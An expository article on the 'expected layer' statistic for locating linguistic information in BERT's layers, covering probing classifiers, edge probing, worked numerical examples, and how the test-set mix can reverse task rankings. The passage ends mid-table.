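# The expected layer: a summary of where a transformer encodes linguistic information, and how it depends on the test data

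## Layers, probes and the classical language-processing pipeline

The expected layer is a single number that summarizes how deep in a neural language model the information for a linguistic task, such as telling nouns from verbs, becomes available. Tenney, Das and Pavlick introduced it in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) and used it to argue that BERT, a language model from Google, processes a sentence in roughly the same order as older language software: word classes first, then grammar, then who did what to whom. In 2021, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend showed that the mix of examples in the test set affects the number and can change the ranking of tasks. Whether researchers can compare linguistic tasks by depth therefore depends on how they compute the statistic and on what data.

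### Tokens, embeddings and layers

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that it learned in training. BERT forms the token's starting vector by adding two others to this one, one for the token's position and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018).

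These starting vectors make up the embedding layer, or layer 0. They do not depend on the neighbouring words, so "bear" has the same embedding as a noun and as a verb. Li (2022) uses this example in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* to illustrate the weakness of fixed word vectors.

The layers above bring in the context. BERT is a transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation. Each transformer layer takes in one vector per token and puts out one vector per token, in two steps. In the attention step, the layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of every token in the text, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of all the values under those weights:

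Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Several of these "attention heads" run in parallel. In the second step, a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. After each step, the layer adds the step's input to its output, so the step revises the vector more than it replaces it. Information from lower layers can survive this way, but isn't guaranteed to.

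Every token in BERT can attend to every other token, on either side, from layer 1. The architecture therefore does not require a high layer to relate two distant words. If such relations become readable only in later layers, that is a result of training.

The two main versions of BERT are BERT-base, with 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, and BERT-large, with 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues trained both on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They hid 15% of the tokens and had the model predict them from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Neither task used grammatical labels such as "noun" or "subject", but the model still learned word vectors that depend heavily on context. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*,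 Ethayarajh (2019) found that in every layer of BERT and two other models, a fixed vector per word explained on average less than 5% of the variation in that word's vectors. The vectors were also more specific to their context in higher layers.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict a linguistic label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a model f that turns a text x into vectors f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g that maps those vectors to a property z, such as word class. The probe's score depends on the model, the model's training data, the choice of g, and the labelled dataset used to train and test g.

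BERT stays frozen, so only the probe's weights change during training. Engineers usually adjust all of BERT's weights to fit a new task, but Tenney, Das and Pavlick wanted to know what BERT had learned in its original training. Adjusting its weights could have changed its vectors to suit the probe.

A high score is limited evidence that the vectors encode a property, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) notes that a probe can memorise that "walk" goes with the label "verb" and never use the word's role in the sentence. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, so that only a probe that memorised words could do well. They used vectors from ELMo,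 an older language model with two contextual layers. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real part-of-speech tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the linear one, although the two were almost equally accurate on the real tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to check whether a probe has learned the task by itself.

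A low score is not conclusive either, since the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract. Even a sound positive result does not show that the model uses the information. Belinkov reviews experiments that edited a model's vectors to test this, with mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted the vectors in the direction indicated by a probe for subject–verb agreement, and the model's predictions improved on sentences designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the vectors, and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily make word prediction much worse. The safest reading of a good probe score is that the information is present and fairly easy to extract.

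Belinkov also points out that researchers had hardly studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect results, a gap that matters a good deal for the expected layer.

### Edge probing and its eight tasks

The expected layer is computed on tasks from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019). The paper's method, edge probing, puts very different linguistic tasks into one format. The probe receives one or two spans (runs of consecutive tokens) and predicts a label for the span or for the relation between the two. It receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through the model's layers.

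The probe first shrinks each vector to 256 numbers. It then takes a learned weighted average of the vectors in each span and, if there are two spans, joins the two averages. A small two-layer network takes the result and gives a separate probability for each label. To draw on several model layers, the probe uses scalar mixing, a learned weighted average of a token's vectors from those layers, with one weight per layer.

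Five of the tasks share the example sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand." The other three need examples from their own datasets. The last column of the table gives the scores that Tenney, Xia and colleagues measured on BERT-large, first from the embeddings alone and then from a mix of all layers.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Example | Dataset | F1: layer 0 / all layers |
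|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | The word class of one token | "brand": noun | OntoNotes 5.0 | 88.1 / 96.9 |
| Constituents | The type of phrase a span forms | "is a global brand": verb phrase | OntoNotes 5.0 | 69.0 / 87.0 |
| Dependencies | The grammatical relation of a word to the word it depends on | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun": subject | English Web Treebank | 80.2 / 95.4 |
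| Entities | The category of a named thing | "Disney": organisation | OntoNotes 5.0 | 91.8 / 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | The part a phrase plays in what a verb describes | "is" and "The important thing about Disney": ARG1 | OntoNotes 5.0 | 76.5 / 92.3 |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Disney" and "it": yes | OntoNotes 5.0 | 75.7 / 91.4 |
| Semantic proto-roles | Finer properties of a participant, several of which can hold at once | "It" and "endorsed" in a sentence about a White House strategy: was aware, existed afterwards | SPR1, drawn from the Penn Treebank | 79.6 / 85.8 |
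| Relation classification | The real-world relation between two things | "burst" and "pressure" in a sentence about water pipes: cause and effect | SemEval 2010 Task 8 | 56.2 / 82.4 |

In the role labels for "Mary pushed John", Mary is ARG0, the one who acts, and John is ARG1, the one acted upon. A proto-role label would record, for instance, whether Mary was aware of pushing.

The probe receives the correct spans and only has to label them. A full parser or coreference system must also find the spans, so these scores are weak evidence of how well BERT would parse text or resolve coreference on its own.

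The layer 0 scores are high because much of each task needs no context, and for entities all the higher layers together add under five points. Comparing against layer 0 also helps guard against the memorising problem. The edge probe has a hidden layer, the kind of probe that Hewitt and Liang found unselective, but it can memorise words from the embeddings just as it can from higher layers, so its gain over layer 0 is less likely to be mere memorising. Only part of that gain comes from training the encoder. When Tenney, Xia and colleagues replaced ELMo's learned weights above the embeddings with random ones, the probe still improved on the embeddings, and the learned weights accounted for a little over 70% of the full gain.

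The datasets also differ in ways that have nothing to do with linguistics. The test set for part-of-speech tagging has about 212,000 items and the one for proto-roles about 1,100. For coreference, OntoNotes marks only the pairs of mentions that refer to the same thing, so the researchers made negative examples from all the remaining pairs. That rule affects how many pairs are negative and how far apart the two mentions in a negative pair typically are. Another reasonable rule would have produced a different test set.

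### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy, the share of items a classifier labels correctly, works well when every item has exactly one label. A proto-role item can have several, and the edge probe makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each possible label, so F1 is the common score for all eight tasks.

F1 combines precision, the share of the assigned labels that are right, with recall, the share of the right labels that the probe assigned. With TP for correct assignments, FP for wrong ones and FN for missed ones:

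F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a probe assigns 100 labels, 90 of them correct, and misses 20 others it should have assigned. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 90/110, or about 0.82, and its F1 is 180/210, or about 0.86. To compute micro-averaged F1, researchers add up the counts over all labels before applying the formula, so common labels affect the score more than rare ones. If every item has exactly one correct label and the probe always assigns exactly one, micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy.

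F1 is not generally an average over examples, because its denominator depends on the probe's predictions. The F1 of a whole test set therefore may not equal the average of its parts' F1 scores, weighted by the number of examples in each. Tenney, Das and Pavlick acknowledge this in a footnote, which is why they call the expected layer a "pseudo" expectation.

### The classical pipeline

Before neural networks became standard, engineers commonly built language software as a chain of separate programs. A tagger assigned word classes, and a parser used them to work out the grammar. The programs that followed usually recognised named entities, then assigned semantic roles, and finally resolved coreference by linking pronouns and names that referred to the same thing. This order was convenient for engineering, but it also reflected the idea that later decisions about language depend on earlier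 ones.

BERT lacks the classical pipeline's separate parts, but its layers run in a fixed sequence. The poster for *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* asks whether those layers make sequential decisions, and whether BERT learns linguistic abstractions or is just good at summarising which words occur together. BERT was trained without grammatical labels, so finding the classical order in its layers would be some evidence that it learns abstractions.

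*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) examined three kinds of language model. Part-of-speech tagging worked best from the first layer of the recurrent network, the second layer of the transformer and the third layer of the convolutional network. The best layers for constituents were at or above those, and the best layers for linking pronouns to nouns were near the top. Tenney, Das and Pavlick later reported the pipeline order in BERT, but *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) disputes that conclusion.

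### Why not pick the best layer?

Peters and colleagues located a task by training a separate probe on each layer and seeing which probe scored highest. This method has several weaknesses as a way to find where the information becomes available.

Linguistic information may be spread across more than one layer. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch and a multilingual BERT and found that even the information for part-of-speech tagging was spread over different parts of the network. They suggest that combining layers may be more useful than selecting the best one.

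A model can also lose information in its higher layers. Peters and colleagues found that the top layers specialise in predicting words, at the expense of features that other tasks need. On constituents, Tenney, Xia and colleagues scored 80.1 with BERT-large's top layer joined to the embeddings, and 87.0 with a mix of all layers. Some useful information in the middle layers was evidently harder to read at the top. When scores rise and then fall across layers, the peak marks the layer where the information is easiest to read, which can be well above the layer where most of it first appeared.

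The best layer's lead is also often small and may reflect the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points to 26.0). They suggest that the first layer may be slightly ahead on accuracy because a probe can identify words more easily from it.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick dealt with the first two problems by making the probes cumulative. Each probe can use layer l and every layer below it, so it can combine information spread across layers and still use information that a higher layer has lost. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by how much adding each layer improves the score.

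## How the expected layer is defined and computed

To find the expected layer of a task, a researcher needs a frozen model, a labelled training set and a separate labelled set for scoring. For a model with L contextual layers, the researcher trains L + 1 cumulative probes, from one that uses only the embeddings of layer 0 to one that uses every layer. The expected layer depends only on how the score changes from each probe to the next.

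### Scalar mixing

A cumulative probe has to combine the vectors of several layers. If it joined them end to end, its input would grow with every layer, and so would the number of weights it has to learn. A higher score might then reflect nothing more than a bigger probe. Tenney, Das and Pavlick avoided this with scalar mixing, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, had introduced along with ELMo. The probe that reaches up to layer l represents token i by a single vector:

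h_i = γ [s(0) h_i(0) + s(1) h_i(1) + … + s(l) h_i(l)]

Here h_i(k) is the vector of token i at layer k, s(k) is the weight of layer k, and γ is a number that scales the whole mix. The weights come from a softmax:

s(k) = exp(a(k)) / [exp(a(0)) + exp(a(1)) + … + exp(a(l))]

The probe learns one number a(k) for each layer, and the softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to one. If a(0), a(1) and a(2) were 0, 0 and 1, the weights would be 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The probe also learns γ, which doesn't affect the layers' relative weights but can matter a lot for training. When Peters and colleagues used only ELMo's top layer and left γ out, training for semantic roles failed completely.

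Each layer added to the mix gives the probe only one more parameter and doesn't change the length of the mixed vector. Probes that mix different numbers of layers are therefore almost the same size, so a difference in their scores should mostly come from the extra layers.

Scalar mixing also restricts the probe to one set of layer weights for every token of every sentence. These weights must work reasonably well across the whole training set, so the probe cannot use layer 2 for easy examples and layer 10 for hard ones. The probe also receives only the blended vector, so information from a low layer may be harder to extract once other layers are mixed in.

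### Cumulative probes and differential scores

Each of the L + 1 probes has its own mixing weights and its own classifier, so eight tasks on the 24-layer BERT-large take 200 probes. Training follows the procedure of Tenney, Xia and colleagues. The probe learns by minimising binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when the probe gives a low probability to a right label or a high one to a wrong label. After every 1,000 training steps (100 for the small proto-role dataset), the program tests the probe on a validation set. Training stops when 20 of these checks have shown no improvement.

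S(l) is the score, on held-out data, of the probe that can use layers up to l. Tenney, Das and Pavlick report F1 on the development set, which is separate from the training set. If they also used these examples to decide when to stop training, all the scores would be slightly too high, but probably by similar amounts, and a shift common to all the scores cancels out of the expected layer.

The expected layer can be computed with metrics other than F1. For example, *Derivational Probing* (2025), a study of how BERT builds a sentence's grammatical tree, used the share of the tree's edges that the probe recovered. The study also trained its probes with five random seeds and reported how much the results varied.

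The differential score is the improvement from adding layer l:

Δ(l) = S(l) − S(l−1)

There is one differential score for each contextual layer, from Δ(1) to Δ(L). The expected layer is the average layer number, with the differential scores as weights:

E = [1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + L·Δ(L)] / [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L)]

In the denominator, each score from S(1) to S(L − 1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel. This leaves S(L) − S(0), the total gain from the contextual layers over the embeddings alone. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) gives the same definition for BERT-base.

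The formula averages layer numbers, so a step from layer 1 to layer 2 counts as much as a step from layer 11 to layer 12, an assumption that is open to dispute.

### A worked example

The following scores are invented, for a model with four contextual layers.

| Layer l | S(l) | Δ(l) | l × Δ(l) | Share of total gain reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
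| 2 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Sum | | 0.30 | 0.53 | |

The expected layer is 0.53/0.30, or about 1.77. Half of the total gain comes from layer 1, which keeps the average low even though the score continues to rise up to the top layer.

If the last score is 0.86 instead of 0.90, adding layer 4 makes the probe slightly worse, and Δ(4) is −0.02. The weighted sum becomes 0.15 + 0.18 + 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.37, the total gain becomes 0.26, and the expected layer falls to about 1.42, although nothing has changed in layers 0 to 3.

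### The same statistic in another form

A little algebra, which is not a finding of any of these studies, makes the formula easier to interpret. Write out the numerator:

1·[S(1) − S(0)] + 2·[S(2) − S(1)] + … + L·[S(L) − S(L−1)]

S(1) appears once with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so −S(1) remains. The same happens to every score up to S(L−1), while S(0) appears only once, with a minus sign. The numerator is therefore

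L·S(L) − [S(0) + S(1) + … + S(L−1)]

The bracket holds L scores, so measuring every score from S(0) leaves the total unchanged. The first of them then becomes zero and drops out:

L·[S(L) − S(0)] − {[S(1) − S(0)] + … + [S(L−1) − S(0)]}

Dividing by the total gain gives

E = L − Σ (S(l) − S(0)) / (S(L) − S(0)), summed over l = 1 to L−1

Each term in the sum is the share of the total gain that the probe has reached by layer l, as listed in the last column of the table. In the example, E = 4 − (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.93) = 1.77, as before. If the score approaches its final value at an earlier layer, these shares are larger and the expected layer is lower.

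The expected layer depends only on each layer's share of the total improvement, so adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change it. A second task with scores of 0.900, 0.915, 0.924, 0.928 and 0.930 has the same expected layer as the first, 1.77, although context improves its score by only three points instead of thirty. A low expected layer therefore means that most of the improvement from context comes from the lower layers, not that the task needs little context.

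The expected layer is an average, so tasks whose gains are spread differently over the layers can have the same value. In a 24-layer model, a task with its whole gain at layer 12 would have an expected layer of 12, and so would a task with half its gain at layer 1 and half at layer 23. Tenney, Das and Pavlick also report how unevenly the differential scores are spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform spread. The divergence is zero when every layer contributes equally and grows as the gain concentrates in a few layers.

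### Which examples count

Tenney, Das and Pavlick describe the expected layer as approximately the layer at which the probe labels an example correctly, provided that this happens at layer 1 or above. Suppose the invented scores are accuracies on 100 examples, and that once a probe gets an example right, every deeper probe does too. Then 60 examples are right from the embeddings alone, 15 become right at layer 1, 9 at layer 2, 4 at layer 3 and 2 at layer 4, while 10 are never right. The expected layer is exactly the average layer at which the 30 examples in the middle group, those that become right at layers 1 to 4, do so.

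The other 70 examples do not directly affect the average. The researchers left out the 60 "trivial" ones to focus on the layers that bring in context. If they had counted these as layer 0, the average would have been 53/90, or about 0.59. No probe gets the remaining ten right, so they have no layer to include in the average. BERT may lack the information, or the probe may be unable to extract it.

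The omitted share differs greatly between tasks. In the BERT-large scores of Tenney, Xia and colleagues, the contextual layers add about nine points of F1 for part-of-speech tagging and 26 for relation classification. Comparing the two tasks by depth therefore means comparing a small, unusually context-dependent part of the tagging data with a much larger part of the relation data.

In practice, expected layers are not true averages over examples, for two reasons. The first is that a rise of two points in F1 need not mean that two more examples in a hundred are right, which is why the expectation is called "pseudo". *Derivational Probing* avoids this problem by using an edge score, which divides the number of correct edges by the number of edges in the reference trees. That denominator is the same for every probe, so each edge counts equally.

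The second reason applies even to accuracy. A deeper probe is a newly trained classifier with a new mix of layers, so it can misclassify examples that a shallower probe got right. The differential score records only the net change. If adding layer 2 made 12 examples right and three others wrong, Δ(2) would be 0.09, the same as if nine had become right and none wrong. When many examples switch between right and wrong as layers are added, the expected layer can differ noticeably from the average layer at which examples first become right.

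### Negative differences

In principle, a probe with access to one more layer should do at least about as well as one without it, because it can give the new layer a weight close to zero. This holds more reliably on the training data than on new data. Tenney, Das and Pavlick note that a new layer can add distracting features that the probe overfits to, which lowers performance, and they saw this particularly in the last one or two layers. But in *Derivational Probing*, the edge scores did not fall in the later layers on average, which the study attributes to its use of a weighted average over all layers from 0 to l.

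The expected-layer formula includes negative differences, and their effect depends on where they occur. A drop at the final layer reduces the total gain, so the gain up to each earlier layer becomes a larger share of the total and the expected layer falls. A temporary dip at an earlier layer raises the expected layer. If S(2) in the original example were 0.73 instead of 0.84, with the other scores unchanged, Δ(2) would be −0.02 and the expected layer would rise from 1.77 to 2.13, because more of the gain would come at layer 3.

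Large enough drops in score can push the expected layer outside the range from 1 to L. For example, scores of 0.60, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80 give an expected layer of −0.5, which makes no sense as a depth.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, use a related measure that treats losses differently. They compare a probe on two neighbouring layers with a probe on the lower of the two. They set any negative gain to zero, on the grounds that the layer has contributed no gain, and divide each gain by the sum of the positive ones. Applying the same rule to the example that ends in 0.86 would give an expected layer of 0.45/0.28, or about 1.61, instead of 1.42.

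Setting falls in the score to zero keeps the expected layer between 1 and L, but noise in the upper layers then tends to raise it. When a score has levelled off and only fluctuates at random, the small rises and falls mostly cancel in the original formula. With the falls set to zero, only the rises remain, and they add weight to the upper layers. Neither treatment is clearly better, and readers comparing expected layers from different studies need to know which one each study used.

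### Small total gain

The expected layer is unstable when the total gain is small, because the total gain is the denominator of the formula. If the total gain is zero, the expected layer is undefined. If the last score were 0.005 too low in each of the two invented tasks with an expected layer of 1.77, the expected layer would fall to 1.73 for the task with a total gain of 0.30 and to 1.32 for the task with a total gain of 0.03.

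According to the rearranged formula, an error of size e in an intermediate score moves the expected layer by e divided by the total gain, while a small error in the last score moves it about (L − E) times as much. With 24 layers and an expected layer of 8, the last score would have about 16 times the influence of an intermediate one. The drops that Tenney, Das and Pavlick noticed at the top of the model are therefore where they can affect the expected layer most.

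The Winograd-style coreference task in earlier experiments by Tenney, Xia and colleagues is a real example of a tiny gain. The probe has to decide, for example, whether "they" refers to the characters or the audiences in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy." On BERT-base, the probe scored 54.3 from the embeddings and 54.9 from a mix of all layers, with a 95% confidence interval of about three points on either side, so the true gain might well be zero or negative. An error of 0.6 points in one intermediate score would move the expected layer by a whole layer, which would make the expected layer for this task close to meaningless. The task is not among the eight in the later paper on BERT's layers.

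Those eight tasks have larger gains, but some are still small enough for noise to matter. The proto-role score on BERT-base rose from 79.2 to 86.1, with an interval of about one point either way. If the expected layer were 6, an error of one point in the last score alone would move it by roughly 0.9 layers. The actual uncertainty is probably lower, since all the probes are scored on the same examples and share some errors. Even so, a difference of half a layer between proto-roles and another task would be weak evidence about their order. Noise matters less for dependencies, where the total gain was 15 points and the interval was half a point or less.

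### The centre of gravity

The same paper by Tenney, Das and Pavlick defines a second summary, the centre of gravity. It uses only the probe that has access to all the layers, and takes the average layer number with that probe's mixing weights:

C = 0·s(0) + 1·s(1) + … + L·s(L)

The weights already add up to one, so there is no need to divide by their sum. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) explains that the softmax makes it possible to treat them as a probability distribution over layers. This distribution includes layer 0, so equal weights on all layers give a centre of gravity of L/2, or 12 for BERT-large. Equal differential scores would give an expected layer of 12.5.

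The expected layer and the centre of gravity can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose that a word's grammatical role becomes readable at layer 3, and that layer 6 has the same information in a form that is easier to extract. The probe that uses layers up to 3 may already score as well as any later probe, so the gain ends at layer 3. The full probe may still give most of its weight to layer 6, which would put the centre of gravity above the expected layer. The expected layer is closer to a measure of when the information becomes available, while the centre of gravity is closer to a measure of which layers the full probe weights most heavily.

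De Vries and colleagues observed that mixing weights mostly formed smooth curves across the layers, although the probe has no information about layer order, so the weights are not arbitrary. The task may still determine them only loosely. Peters and colleagues compared a penalty strong enough to turn ELMo's mix into a plain average with a weak one that let the weights vary. The weak penalty improved the score by only 0.2 points on each of three tasks: question answering, textual entailment and semantic roles. Very different weights can evidently perform almost equally well, at least in a model with three layers to mix. A strong penalty would also push the centre of gravity towards L/2 for every task. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* that the weights also depend on the length of each layer's vectors.

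Fayyaz and colleagues kept the idea of a centre of gravity but replaced the mixing weights with a separate score for each layer, called compression:

c(l) = N log₂(K) / MDL(l)

The compression of layer l is c(l) = N log₂(K) / MDL(l), where N is the number of examples and K is the number of possible labels. The numerator is the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels without the model's help. MDL(l), the minimum description length, is the number of bits needed with the help of a probe on layer l, including the bits needed to learn the probe. A compression of 1 means that the layer's vectors don't help. The centre of gravity of the compressions is the sum of l × c(l) over all layers, divided by the sum of c(l).

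This version weights each layer by its score, while the expected layer weights it by its improvement over the layer below. A layer that only keeps what lower layers already provided still receives a high weight in this version, which tends to pull the result towards the middle of the model. With the invented scores as weights for layers 0 to 4, the result is 8.67/3.97, or about 2.18, which is close to the midpoint of 2. The expected layer for the same scores is 1.77. The two statistics are therefore not interchangeable, even when both are in units of layers.

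The original centre of gravity also differs from the expected layer in that it does not depend on the test set. It is computed from mixing weights that the probe learns entirely from the training set. De Vries and colleagues note that these weights therefore do not indicate how important a layer is for unseen data, and Tenney, Das and Pavlick likewise say that the weights do not correspond to a distribution over data. Each task has a single set of weights, so separate values for short and long sentences would require training new probes. The expected layer is computed from scores on particular examples, so a researcher can train the probes once and then compute it for any sufficiently large subset of the test set, as Slobodkin and colleagues did.

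## Why the value depends on the mix of examples

A researcher can change a task's expected layer without changing BERT or the trained probes, by scoring the probes on different examples. The expected layer is roughly the average layer at which context lets a probe get an example right. If probes get some kinds of example right at lower layers than others, this average depends on how many of each kind the test set contains. The size of the effect follows from the definition alone. The derivation below is not a result of any of the studies, and its task scores are invented.

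### Share times gain

Suppose the score is accuracy, the probes stay fixed, and every test example belongs to exactly one group c, such as short or long examples. Let p(c) be the group's share of the test set, and let S_c(l) be the accuracy on that group when the probe uses layers up to l. Each group then has its own differential scores Δ_c(l), total gain G_c = S_c(L) − S_c(0), and expected layer E_c.

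Accuracy on the whole test set is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by their shares:

S(l) = Σ p(c) S_c(l), summed over the groups c

Subtracting the score one layer down gives the same relation for the differential scores:

Δ(l) = Σ p(c) Δ_c(l)

The expected layer of a group is the sum of l × Δ_c(l) over all layers, divided by G_c, so that sum equals G_c E_c. For the whole test set, the numerator of the expected layer is therefore Σ p(c) G_c E_c. The denominator is the total gain, Σ p(c) G_c. Dividing one by the other gives

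E = Σ w(c) E_c, with w(c) = p(c) G_c / Σ p(k) G_k

where the sum under the fraction runs over all groups k. The expected layer of a mixed test set is a weighted average of the groups' expected layers, and each group's weight is proportional to its share times its total gain.

A group's share times its gain is proportional to the number of correct answers that context adds in that group. If a test set has 700 short examples and 300 long ones, and context raises accuracy by 0.10 on the short ones and 0.40 on the long ones, the contextual layers add 70 correct short examples and 120 correct long ones. Long examples therefore have 63% of the weight, although they make up only 30% of the test set. If the expected layer is 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones, it is 4.9 for the whole set, while an average weighted by share alone would be 3.9.

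Examples that every probe gets right don't affect the expected layer, and they can make up most of a test set. Tenney, Das and Pavlick report that 89% of part-of-speech tags in their data are already correct at layer 0. Adding thousands more such words would not change the expected layer if the deeper probes also got them right, but adding a few hundred words that need context could change it noticeably.

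The same kind of weighting applies to the risk ratio in epidemiology, which is the risk of an outcome with a treatment divided by the risk without it. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) proves that a population's risk ratio is the average of its groups' risk ratios, weighted by each group's share times its risk without treatment. In one invented population, a quarter are men, whose risk rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with treatment, and three quarters are women, whose risk rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The risk ratios are 1.5 for men and 2 for women. Averaging them by share gives 1.875, but the ratio for the whole population is 0.5625/0.3125, or 1.8. The expected layer is also a ratio of two averages, so it too generally differs from the average of the groups' values weighted by share.

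### Why this is only approximate for F1

The derivation fails for F1 at its first step, which averages the groups' scores using fixed shares as weights. *Simple Weak Coresets for Non-Decomposable Classification Measures* (2023) lists F1 among the measures that do not decompose into a sum over data points.

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of labels the probe assigned plus the number of correct labels it should have assigned. Call this D_c(l) for group c and the probe that reaches layer l. Then

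F1(l) = Σ D_c(l) F1_c(l) / Σ D_c(l)

At any one layer, the F1 of the whole set is therefore still a weighted average of the groups' F1 scores, but the weights depend on how many labels the probe assigns, which can change from one probe to the next. If each group's number of assigned labels stays the same across probes, the decomposition is exact, with each group weighted by its share of D instead of its share of the examples. The number stays roughly the same when the probes almost always assign one label per item, but an edge probe may assign none when its confidence in every label is low.

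The following example has two contextual layers and two groups with 100 correct labels each.

| Layer | Short: right / assigned | Short: F1 | Long: right / assigned | Long: F1 | Whole set: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 100 | 0.50 | 20 / 100 | 0.20 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 90 / 100 | 0.90 | 40 / 100 | 0.40 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 90 / 100 | 0.90 | 30 / 50 | 0.40 | 0.686 |

Both groups make their entire F1 gain at layer 1, so each has an expected layer of exactly 1. The whole set has an expected layer of 1.11 because its F1 also rises at layer 2. That rise occurs only because the probe assigns fewer labels to long examples, which have the lower F1, so they carry less weight in the overall score.

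The error here is about a tenth of a layer, even though the last probe assigns only half as many labels to the long examples. The decomposition is probably a good guide to differences of a layer or more, even with F1. It is less reliable for small differences and for tasks with a small total gain.

### A reversal between two tasks

Suppose that task A has an expected layer of 3 on short examples and 6 on long ones, and that task B has 2 and 5. Task B is one layer lower on both kinds of example. Let context improve accuracy by the same amount in all four cases, so that only the shares matter. If A's test set is 90% short and B's is 90% long, the expected layers are

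A: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3

B: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7

B now appears to come 1.4 layers later than A, although it comes earlier on short examples and earlier on long ones.

This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Karl Pearson described the effect in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, and its name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (2020) compared Chinese data from February 2020 with Italian data from March and found that the share of patients who died was lower in Italy in every age group but higher overall. The ages of the recorded cases differed greatly between the two countries, and a larger share of Italy's cases were in the age groups where the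 disease was most often fatal.

In the example with two tasks, the mix of examples corresponds to age. Long examples have an expected layer three layers higher than short ones, while the tasks differ by only one layer within each group, so a difference in mix can outweigh the difference between the tasks. With equal gains, B has the higher expected layer whenever its share of long examples exceeds A's by more than 33⅓ percentage points. If the shares were 40% for A and 70% for B, A would still be slightly higher, at 4.2 compared with 4.1.

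Reversals are rare when the groups are unrelated to the things being compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which the probability of a reversal was no more than 3% in randomly generated tables. But the mix of examples in a linguistic task is not random. A name is usually a few words long, while a pronoun can be far from the noun it refers to. Slobodkin and colleagues point out that a reversal can occur when the groups have different weights in the two tasks, and they produced one in BERT by choosing the context lengths of the test examples.

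The expected layer can fairly be read as a description of a particular test set, with the mix of examples as part of the task. If coreference in ordinary text often links distant expressions, an expected layer that reflects this distance describes coreference correctly. But Tenney, Das and Pavlick took the order of the tasks as evidence that syntactic information appears before semantic information. If the order would reverse on examples of equal length, the kind of linguistic information involved cannot explain it.

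### Why equal shares are not enough

For ordinary rates, such as the share of patients who recover, a reversal is impossible if both sides of the comparison have the same mix of groups. The two averages then use the same weights, so the side that is higher in every group is also higher overall. A researcher might hope to make two linguistic tasks comparable in the same way, by giving both test sets the same proportion of short examples.

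This does not work for the expected layer, because its weights also include the gains. In the next example, the four expected layers are the same as before, and each test set has 50 short and 50 long examples. Context now helps task A mainly on short examples and task B mainly on long ones.

| | A, short | A, long | B, short | B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total gain | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
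| Correct examples added by context | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Expected layer | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

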